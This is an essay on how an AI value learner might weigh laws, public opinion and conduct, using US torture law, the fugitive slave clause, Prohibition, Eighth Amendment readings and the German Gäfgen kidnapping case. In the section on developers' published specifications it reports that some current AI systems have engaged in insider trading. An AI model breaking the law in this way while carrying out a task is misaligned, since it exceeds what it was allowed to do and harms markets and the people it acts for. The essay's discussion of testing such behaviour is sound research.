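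Whether a system built to follow human preferences would obey a good law depends on when it learns those preferences. A commenter on an earlier post by O'Keefe, *Law-Following AI 1*, objected that such a system would obey an obviously good law anyway, but in June 2009 it would have found a narrow majority in favour of torture. The commenter could answer that a law most people reject is not obviously good, but the laws that add most to such a system are those that people are sometimes tempted to break.

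### Unjust laws and human rights

If law alone sets the lower bound, a change in the law also changes the bound. Kolt and colleagues think a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about cases such as a tax law that harms a minority too weak to challenge it. But a system that chose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law. One response they suggest is to align systems with the human rights in international law, even where national law violates them.

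This response works well for torture. If Congress repealed the bans and the president withdrew from the Convention, a system that followed only American law might help the officer, while a system bound by international human rights would still refuse. But the argument from legitimacy would then be weaker, because the system would be overruling a public decision by an elected legislature on the basis of agreements that dictatorships also joined. A designer who accepts this result is probably relying on the view that torture is wrong whoever permits it.

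Kolt and colleagues also worry about systems that obey the law too rigidly. Courts excuse some lawbreaking, for example when a defendant pleads necessity, and many people admire civil disobedience. But the Justice Department's lawyers also offered interrogators the necessity defence in 2002, so a general exception for necessity would allow the officer's request. The Convention suggests a narrower solution. A system could allow a self-driving car to break the speed limit on the way to hospital while accepting no emergency as a reason to torture.

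### What people would endorse on reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a goal for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. The system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together, and then act on the wishes they would share.

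Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to torture. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he must stop Steve from hurting people. A system that can examine Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The intelligence officer may be like Fred if anger is his real motive. But he may sincerely want to prevent an attack, and the AI system has no way to examine his mind.

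Yudkowsky does not let a majority settle what people want. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, self-contradictory one held by 60 per cent. He calls self-contradiction "muddle", and American opinion on torture may be very muddled, because many people support an absolute ban but also accept exceptions. He also suggests that the system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which would make refusing the officer much easier than helping him. Later in the same essay, he makes this rule optional because he does not want the programmers' early choices to become hard to undo.

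He was firmer that if human wishes proved too unpredictable or contradictory, a new system should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. In each case, the officer would not get his schedule. Extrapolation also counts the prisoner's wishes, because it includes all of humanity.

A ratified treaty resembles this kind of reflection in several ways. The Convention's drafters had years to think, knew how governments use emergencies, and had to argue with people from other countries. Treaties also tend to describe the governments people wish they had. But in Yudkowsky's terms, ratifying a treaty is an actual decision, the starting point for extrapolation. If calm people underrate pain, as experiments suggest, better-informed senators might have counted more kinds of treatment as torture. The treaty does not settle what Americans would endorse on reflection,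 but it is better evidence than a quick answer to a pollster.

Yudkowsky opposed building fixed moral principles into an AI system, because a short list leaves out most of what people care about and its writers may be wrong. He also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and noted that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Someone could make a similar argument for dropping the torture ban, although Yudkowsky hoped moral growth would lead people to recognize more of today's normal practices as crimes. His method does not guarantee either result.

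### Reasons and norms in place of preferences

Weighted evidence and extrapolation both start from people's preferences, but some researchers now think that is the wrong place to start. Kolt and colleagues criticise systems that learn to satisfy individual users' revealed preferences, citing Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025). They also mention Levine and colleagues (2025), who draw on contractualism, the view that moral rules are those that everyone affected could reasonably accept.

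In the officer's case, a contractualist system would look for a rule that the prisoner and the possible victims of an attack could both accept. The victims have a serious claim, since they might die. But the prisoner might be the wrong man, and it is hard to see why an innocent prisoner would accept a rule that let his captors keep him awake for a week. This reasoning gives weight to the prisoner's objections, which American law and opinion largely ignored. People would still disagree about the rule, because they also dispute what someone can reasonably reject.

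The theory of appropriateness, which explains behavior by learned norms and context, suggests asking instead what someone in the system's role should do. The choice of role is then very important, because the norms of an interrogator's assistant differ from those of a doctor. Even doctors may abandon their norms under pressure, as the medical monitoring of the CIA's interrogations suggests.

### The same request under different laws

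| Rule | Under the 2015 limit | In 2002, with the secret opinion | If Congress openly permitted the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Refuse | Refuse or help, depending on whether it accepts the opinion | Help, unless higher-ranking law forbids it |
| Weighted evidence | Refuse, unless the claimed benefit is large enough | The same, but a smaller claim might be enough | More likely to help, because the vote is evidence of values |
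| Lower bound | Refuse | Refuse if it rejects the opinion or has another reason to refuse | Refuse if the bound includes human rights; otherwise its other values decide |
| Extrapolation | Refuse or suspend, unless reflection clearly favours helping | The same | The same, since a vote is only a starting point |

The rules differ most clearly in the last column, because an open vote to permit the schedule could have the same marks of a serious commitment as the ban.

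### What developers have published

AI companies already publish specifications for how their systems should behave. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires its systems to comply with applicable laws and ranks its rules in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original constitution for Claude, published in 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 revision does not incorporate the Declaration in that way, though it is meant to give better guidance on conflicts between values.

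A requirement to follow applicable law sets a minimum standard, but it doesn't settle the officer's case, where the dispute is over what the law allows. The Universal Declaration would help the prisoner more, because its ban on torture isn't limited to particular places. But either company can rewrite its specification without a public vote, so neither specification is as hard to change as an ordinary statute.

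A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a system will follow it. Kolt and colleagues report that some current systems have engaged in insider trading. They want outside researchers to test whether systems obey the law while carrying out tasks, as well as whether they can answer legal questions.

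## What can go wrong when commitments rank first

A system that ranks legal commitments above conduct and opinion inherits any flaws in those commitments. This danger is easy to miss with torture, because most people who discuss such a ranking already think the bans are right. The danger is greatest under strict priority, where conduct and opinion cannot correct the law, but a lower bound set by law has several of the same faults.

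### Entrenched wrongs

The US Constitution of 1787 required that a person "held to Service or Labour" in one state who escaped to another "shall be delivered up" to whoever claimed his labour. Delegates from South Carolina proposed this fugitive slave clause late in the Philadelphia convention, which adopted it without a dissenting vote. State conventions then ratified the whole document, and the clause stayed in force until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

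The Fugitive Slave Clause fits the procedural marks of a serious commitment alarmingly well. It had supermajority support, the states ratified it in public, and in 1793 Congress passed a statute to enforce it. When northern states obstructed the return of fugitives, Congress reaffirmed the commitment in 1850 with a harsher act that punished anyone who hid a fugitive with a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison. In 1854 President Franklin Pierce used federal troops to return one man, Anthony Burns, from Boston to slavery in Virginia. A learner looking for costly enforcement and for reaffirmation after violations would have found more of both here than in the history of the torture statute.

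A designer could exclude the clause by adding a requirement that the people a rule burdens had a say in making it. Enslaved people had none, whereas the officials whom the torture bans restrain could vote and lobby. But this test would have persuaded few of the delegates in 1787, who did not regard enslaved people as members of the body making the commitment. Anyone applying the test has to decide first who counts as a member, and that was a large part of the moral question. The test also excludes more than most designers would want, since immigration laws burden foreigners who had no vote on them.

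Another option is to rank first only the rules that forbid something. The torture bans would qualify, but the fugitive slave clause would not, because it orders people to hand someone over. However, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 also forbade hiding fugitives, so a system that honoured only prohibitions would still have refused to help a family conceal a runaway. The hearings held under the act would have been a better warning. The act barred the alleged fugitive from testifying, and it paid the official who heard the case ten dollars for sending him south and five for releasing him. A system that checked for fair hearings would have had good reason to distrust those decisions, but the check would have given it no reason to distrust the clause itself.

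Prohibition shows a different kind of failure. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink. Campaigners had argued for such a ban for decades, and all but two of the 48 states eventually ratified it. Drinkers could vote, so the participation test doesn't exclude it. Americans then broke the law on a huge scale, and they repealed it in December 1933, after less than fourteen years in force. The lawbreaking revealed that they had misjudged what they wanted, or what the ban would do, though nothing about the way they adopted it had shown this. A system that gave commitments strict priority would have given that evidence no weight until repeal.

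Anyone who wants to rank first the legal bans on torture therefore has to explain why lawbreaking counted against Prohibition but should not count against these bans. The best explanation is that millions of ordinary people bought drink more or less openly, while a few dozen officials ran the CIA programme in secret. Congress also tightened the torture rules afterwards instead of repealing them. These differences are in the evidence and don't depend on anyone's view of drink or torture.

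No similar explanation is available for the fugitive slave clause. A learner that followed conduct or opinion in the 1850s would hardly have done better than one that ranked law first, since slavery was an everyday practice and most voters tolerated it. But entrenchment made the error harder to correct, and the marks of seriousness would have made a learner that ranked law first more confident in it. Avoiding the error requires some judgement about slavery itself. The proposal by Kolt and colleagues to limit national law by international human rights makes that judgement openly, which seems better than hiding it in a procedural test designed to produce the right answer.

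### One text with several readings

In 1944 Albert Trop, a private in the US Army, walked out of a military stockade in Casablanca and was gone for less than a day. A court martial convicted him of desertion, and he later discovered that he had lost his citizenship as a result. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). Four justices wrote that the Eighth Amendment takes its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

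Ryan explains in *The Death of the Evolving Standards of Decency* that the Court has usually applied this test in two steps. The justices first check whether the laws legislatures have enacted and the sentences judges and juries impose show a consensus. They then judge for themselves whether the punishment serves a legitimate purpose. The Court used the test in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) to ban the execution of intellectually disabled people.

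The test creates a difficulty for a learner that ranks the Constitution above public opinion, because it makes the Constitution's meaning depend partly on public opinion. Stinneford (2024), in *Law, Politics, and the Eighth Amendment*, points out that under the test, strong public support for a punishment makes it constitutional, so judges can strike down only punishments that are already unpopular. He thinks the justices got round this by pretending that the public opposed punishments it supported, and later by relying openly on their own views. A partial reply is that the test works as what Ryan calls a "one-way ratchet", meaning that once the Court has found a punishment too cruel, a change in public opinion is not supposed to bring it back.

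That protection lasts only as long as the Court keeps the test. Ryan describes a shift towards history in three cases about methods of execution, *Baze v. Rees* (2008), *Glossip v. Gross* (2015) and *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), and she fears that the justices will abandon evolving standards altogether. Even people who agree that history should decide disagree about what it shows. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the clause banned only methods of punishment that people considered cruel in the late eighteenth century. Stinneford argues that "unusual" then meant contrary to long usage, so judges should compare a punishment with those traditionally given for similar crimes.

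Stinneford's main evidence is the case of Titus Oates, whose false testimony about a plot to kill the English king sent innocent people to their deaths. The judges could not execute Oates for perjury, so they sentenced him to life imprisonment, repeated whippings and regular sessions in the pillory. English courts had used whipping and the pillory for centuries, but Stinneford argues that the sentence was cruel and unusual because nobody had ever punished perjury so harshly.

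| Reading | Source of the meaning | If a state revived flogging | Life in prison for a record-keeping offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving standards | Current laws and sentences, then the justices' own judgement | Almost certainly banned | Probably allowed, since the Court rarely overturns prison terms |
| Scalia's history | Methods people thought cruel in the late eighteenth century | Allowed, though he called the idea "immensely stupid" | Allowed |
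| Stinneford's history | Punishments in long use for similar crimes | Probably banned, because it fell out of use generations ago | Banned if far harsher than tradition |

The dispute is still open. Alabama wants to execute Joseph Clifton Smith, a convicted murderer whose five IQ scores range from 72 to 78. SCOTUSblog reports that the state's petition attacked *Atkins* itself and the effort to discern evolving standards. On 21 May, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without deciding it, which left in place a lower court's finding that Smith is intellectually disabled. *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that the vote was five to four. *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Court has still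 not settled how states may weigh several IQ scores. A learner that put the Eighth Amendment first could not have determined from its sixteen words whether Americans reject executing a man like Smith.

The readings differ much less on torture. Ryan finds that the Court has consistently read the amendment as banning torture as a punishment, however it has interpreted the rest. Even so, *Glossip* requires a prisoner who challenges a method of execution to identify a feasible alternative that would hurt less. Ryan and Stinneford disagree about nearly everything else, but both point out that this rule could make an agonising method constitutional if the prisoner could find no such alternative.

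A designer might respond by ranking a text first only where the competing readings agree, and treating it as ordinary evidence elsewhere. This would protect the core of the ban and allow for uncertainty about its edges. But anyone could then weaken a commitment by producing a new reading, as the Justice Department's lawyers did in 2002. The learner would need some way to exclude readings that hardly any independent lawyer accepts, which would require it to evaluate lawyers as well as legal texts.

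### Loopholes in the definition

A learner that takes its idea of torture from the torture statute also takes on the statute's limits, and so learns values that few Americans would recognise as their own. It would conclude that Americans object to severe pain only if an official specifically intends it, to mental harm only if it is prolonged, and to either only if the act takes place abroad.

Kim Lane Scheppele explains in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* why the legal line between torture and lesser abuse was so unclear. Human rights treaties usually ban torture together with cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, so a court that found either one had found a violation, and lawyers had little reason to define the difference. Because the torture statute punishes only torture, officials after 2001 had a strong reason to classify their methods as something less than torture.

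The Senate's reservation on cruel treatment had a similar effect. Alberto Gonzales, soon to become attorney general, read it geographically in written answers to the Senate, so that the ban on such treatment did not bind American interrogators abroad. David Luban replies in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* that on this view nothing an American interrogator did overseas could count as cruel, which the senators can hardly have meant. A learner that copied the reservation without taking its purpose into account could reach Gonzales's conclusion.

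Examples can mislead a learner too. Luban observes that when the Justice Department replaced its 2002 memorandum, the new one gave beatings with metal pipes, severed fingers and pulled-out fingernails as examples of torture. A system that learned the concept from those examples would probably decide that keeping a man awake for a week is too different to count, even though the new memorandum did not say that milder methods were lawful.

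The best reply is that legislators keep a criminal definition narrow to give people fair notice, so it covers only the minimum they want to punish. A learner can take from the law that no emergency justifies torture, and learn what counts as torture from broader evidence, including what people say when someone describes a technique to them. But this gives up part of the advantage of ranking law first, because the learner would largely rely on its own judgement to decide what counts as torture, which is the question officials and their lawyers fought over after 2001.

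### Laws passed to influence the system

Governments already sign human rights treaties partly to improve their reputations, and a value learner that relied on treaties would give them another reason. If AI systems in courts, banks and police forces began to treat signed treaties as authoritative, signing could become so useful that insincere governments would sign as often as sincere ones. The learner's reliance on signatures would then have made them useless as evidence of sincerity.

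A government could also entrench what it wants the system to do. In Hungary's 2010 election, the alliance led by the Fidesz party won about 53 per cent of the list vote and just over two-thirds of the seats. The next year it passed a new constitution with only its own members' votes. The constitution required a two-thirds majority to change the rules on subjects such as family policy and pensions. These changes had nothing to do with AI, but a learner that looked for a supermajority and for protection against repeal would have found both, although one political camp had supplied all the votes.

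One defence is to rely only on commitments made before anyone had an incentive to use them to steer AI systems. The United States adopted its three main torture bans between 1791 and 1994, so nobody can have adopted them for that purpose. But a fixed cut-off date would also exclude sincere later commitments, including the 2015 interrogation limit if the designer set the date too early. A more flexible rule would let new laws add to what a system refuses but never subtract from it, so a legislature could not obtain help with torture by entrenching a law that permits it. This rule would protect prisoners fairly well, but it would do less for a journalist whose government entrenches a ban on insulting the state, because the system would then refuse to help her write an article that broke the ban.

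### Choosing which commitments count

Even if every government acts honestly, somebody has to decide which of its acts count as commitments. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible, with one dissenting vote across both chambers. A designer who looked for large majorities would rank that authorisation near the top of the list of commitments, while one who looked for calm deliberation would leave it off. The choice matters because Bush's lawyers relied heavily on the authorisation.

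The Convention raises the same problem, because the Senate consented to the ban on torture and attached limiting conditions in a single resolution. A designer who gives a system the treaty without the conditions is keeping only the part of the Senate's decision he likes. He could argue that the ban expresses a value while the conditions express caution about foreign courts. That may well be true, but he would be relying on his own interpretation of the senators' decision instead of deferring to it.

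A list of enacted laws also omits provisions that legislators voted for but that never became law. In 2004 the Senate voted 96 to 2 for an intelligence bill that would have explicitly extended the ban on torture and inhumane treatment to intelligence officers. Luban reports that the Bush administration successfully opposed the restriction that December. The episode is some evidence that the final law was weaker than many legislators would have accepted, though few senators were probably thinking about this provision when they voted for such a large bill.

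Designers could publish their selection rule in advance and apply it to every country and period, which would at least make favouritism visible. But they already know what American law contains and could pick a rule for the results it gives. Testing the rule on older law would be a useful check, because a rule that ranked every constitutional provision first would look harmless in 2026 but would have supported returning escaped people to slavery in 1850.

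### What an emergency might teach

A ranking that always favours earlier commitments also makes it harder to learn from events. People under threat sometimes discover something true, and the ticking bomb case is the usual argument that they have discovered the ban on torture is too strict. In Scheppele's version, a terrorist has hidden a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will explode within hours, and his captors can save millions of people only by torturing him. Few people want to say that the captors should let the bomb explode. But anyone who would torture him accepts that saving enough lives can outweigh the ban, which leaves only the question of how many lives are enough.

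The argument is older than the September 11 attacks. Scheppele quotes an Argentine general who used a version about an apartment building with two hundred residents to defend torturing his regime's opponents. She found many people using the example and knew of only one, the law professor Charles Black, who did not end up justifying torture in some cases.

After September 2001, Alan Dershowitz asked audiences whether they would support non-lethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, and he reports that nearly everyone raised a hand. He argued that if officials are going to torture in an emergency whatever the law says, they should first have to persuade a judge to issue a warrant. The warrant would leave a record of the decision and make someone accountable for it. He thought this would lead to less torture than a ban that officials quietly break.

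Luban calls the ticking-bomb story an "intellectual fraud". He objects first that it assumes certainty. The captors in the story know that the bomb exists, that they have the right man and that he can tell them where it is, whereas real interrogators seldom know any of this. He discusses a 1995 case in which Philippine police broke a bomb-maker's ribs, burned him with cigarettes and obtained information that stopped a plot to blow up eleven airliners. The police tortured him for weeks before they knew of any such plot, and they would have done the same if there had been no plot to discover.

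The arithmetic is also much harder to accept when the outcome is uncertain. A one per cent chance of saving a thousand people is worth ten lives on average, so someone who cares only about totals could justify torturing up to nine people to get that chance. If one of fifty prisoners might know where Osama bin Laden is hiding, the same reasoning could justify torturing all fifty, although at least 49 of them don't know.

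Luban also objects that the story describes one desperate decision, but governments act through policies and training. Someone has to teach interrogators how to hurt people, and doctors have to keep the prisoners alive. Once an organisation has these people, it tends to use them. Luban writes that Israeli interrogators who had permission for milder methods were using them on two-thirds of their Palestinian prisoners before the country's Supreme Court intervened in 1999. He doubts that Dershowitz's judges would stop the spread, because a political class that accepts torture will appoint judges who accept it too. He notes that Jay Bybee, who signed the 2002 memorandum, became a federal judge.

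These points are strong against warrants but weaker against a single exception. Gregory Fried's review of a book by the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, *On the Ethics of Torture*, describes a 1988 kidnapping in Germany. Police beat a suspect until he revealed where he had shut a child in a wooden box, and they found the child alive. Steinhoff argues that the kidnapper was still attacking the child while he kept silent, so hurting him was a form of defence, like shooting a man who is about to push a child off a roof. He adds that torture did not become widespread in Germany afterwards. He still opposes warrants, because he thinks such cases are too rare to need an institution.

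Fried accepts that torture might be excusable in a case like that one, but he doubts that the argument can be limited to such cases. In a war, thousands of captured officers, planners and scientists may have information that could save lives, and Steinhoff's reasoning would apply to many of them. Fried would therefore let an official who tortured in a true emergency ask for a pardon afterwards, but would never authorise torture in advance.

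Clucas, Johnstone and Ward (2009), in *Torture*, know of no case that incontrovertibly proves the benefits of torture. They describe how Paul Teitgen, a French official in Algiers in the 1950s, held a man who had planted one bomb in the gasworks and was known to have a second. Teitgen refused to have him tortured and "trembled the whole afternoon", but the bomb never went off. A former French intelligence officer later claimed that his colleagues had tortured the man against Teitgen's orders.

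A learner can't learn anything about the world from the ticking-bomb story, because the story stipulates the facts that people would have to establish in a real emergency. A real crisis might show that torture works better or worse than people thought, and a system should be able to take that into account. But people can study the results once the danger has passed and then change the law openly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study was an attempt at this, and the law that followed was stricter. A system that waited for this process would learn more slowly, and in a real ticking-bomb case people could die as a result. Defenders of a strict ban have to accept that possibility, even if they are right that it will almost never happen.

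### The Frankfurt kidnapping

German courts have dealt with a real case close to the imagined one. On 27 September 2002 a law student, Magnus Gäfgen, lured an eleven-year-old boy into his flat in Frankfurt, suffocated him, and demanded a million euros from his parents. Police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him on 30 September. He told them that other kidnappers were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

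The European Court of Human Rights' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) describes what happened next. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, believed the boy might still be alive, without food in the cold. On the evening of the arrest, and twice more the next morning, he ordered officers to inflict pain on Gäfgen while questioning him. His heads of department resisted and proposed confronting Gäfgen with the boy's family instead. Daschner then turned to another officer, who told Gäfgen that a specialist was coming by helicopter to inflict pain that would leave no marks. A police doctor had agreed to supervise. Within about ten minutes, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body. Daschner recorded his order in the police file the same day.

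The courts excluded everything Gäfgen had told investigators, because German law bars statements obtained by such threats even if the accused agrees to their use. They admitted the physical evidence that his statements had led to. At his trial, the judges told him that his earlier statements could not be used as evidence. He then confessed again, and they sentenced him to life imprisonment.

In December 2004 the Frankfurt Regional Court also convicted the two police officers. It rejected their defence of necessity because the German constitution protects human dignity absolutely, with no exceptions and no balancing of interests. In a passage that Clucas and colleagues quote, the judges explained that the constitution's drafters had the cruelties of the Nazi regime in mind and wanted to bar any temptation to repeat them. This is closer to Ulysses' reasoning than anything in the history of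 the American torture statute, and independent courts enforced the rule against officials whom much of the public pitied. The judges did acknowledge that there might be "theoretical borderline cases", but they did not need to decide them because the police had not exhausted other methods.

The punishments were very light. The court cautioned both men and suspended their fines, 3,600 euros for the officer who made the threat and 10,800 for Daschner. It took into account that they had wanted only to save the boy, were exhausted and under great pressure, and had no previous convictions. Daschner later became head of a police headquarters for technology and logistics.

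Gäfgen complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Oette, who worked on an outside submission in the case, writes in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights* that the German courts and both parties agreed that the ban was absolute. The dispute was over how to classify the threat and whether Germany had done enough about it. In June 2010 the court's Grand Chamber held that the threat was inhuman treatment but not cruel enough to be torture. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* reports that the majority called the officers' punishment "manifestly disproportionate" to the breach of such a basic right. ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010) records that the judges split eleven to six on this part of the case. They found by the same margin that Gäfgen's trial had been fair.

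A value learner could learn the wrong lesson from those fines. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that the ban on torture may be broken when the consequences of keeping it are terrible enough, but he would not write this exception into the law. He would ban torture publicly, trust officials to break the ban in extreme cases, and let the courts show them mercy. Clucas and colleagues point out that one could read the Frankfurt judgment this way, as if the court were following a secret rule that people like Gäfgen should be tortured. Moore's arrangement depends on officials not knowing about the mercy in advance. A learner trained on both the statutes and the sentences would be exposed to that mercy, and might infer that the real rule is to threaten torture when a child's life is at stake and accept a suspended fine.

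The court's reasons support a better interpretation. It convicted the officers because the act was wrong. It was lenient mainly because they were exhausted, frightened for the boy and facing a situation that no German criminal court had judged before. Exhaustion and pressure can reduce blame without making the act right. An AI system asked to plan such an interrogation would not be exhausted, so it could learn the rule from the conviction without treating the leniency as permission.
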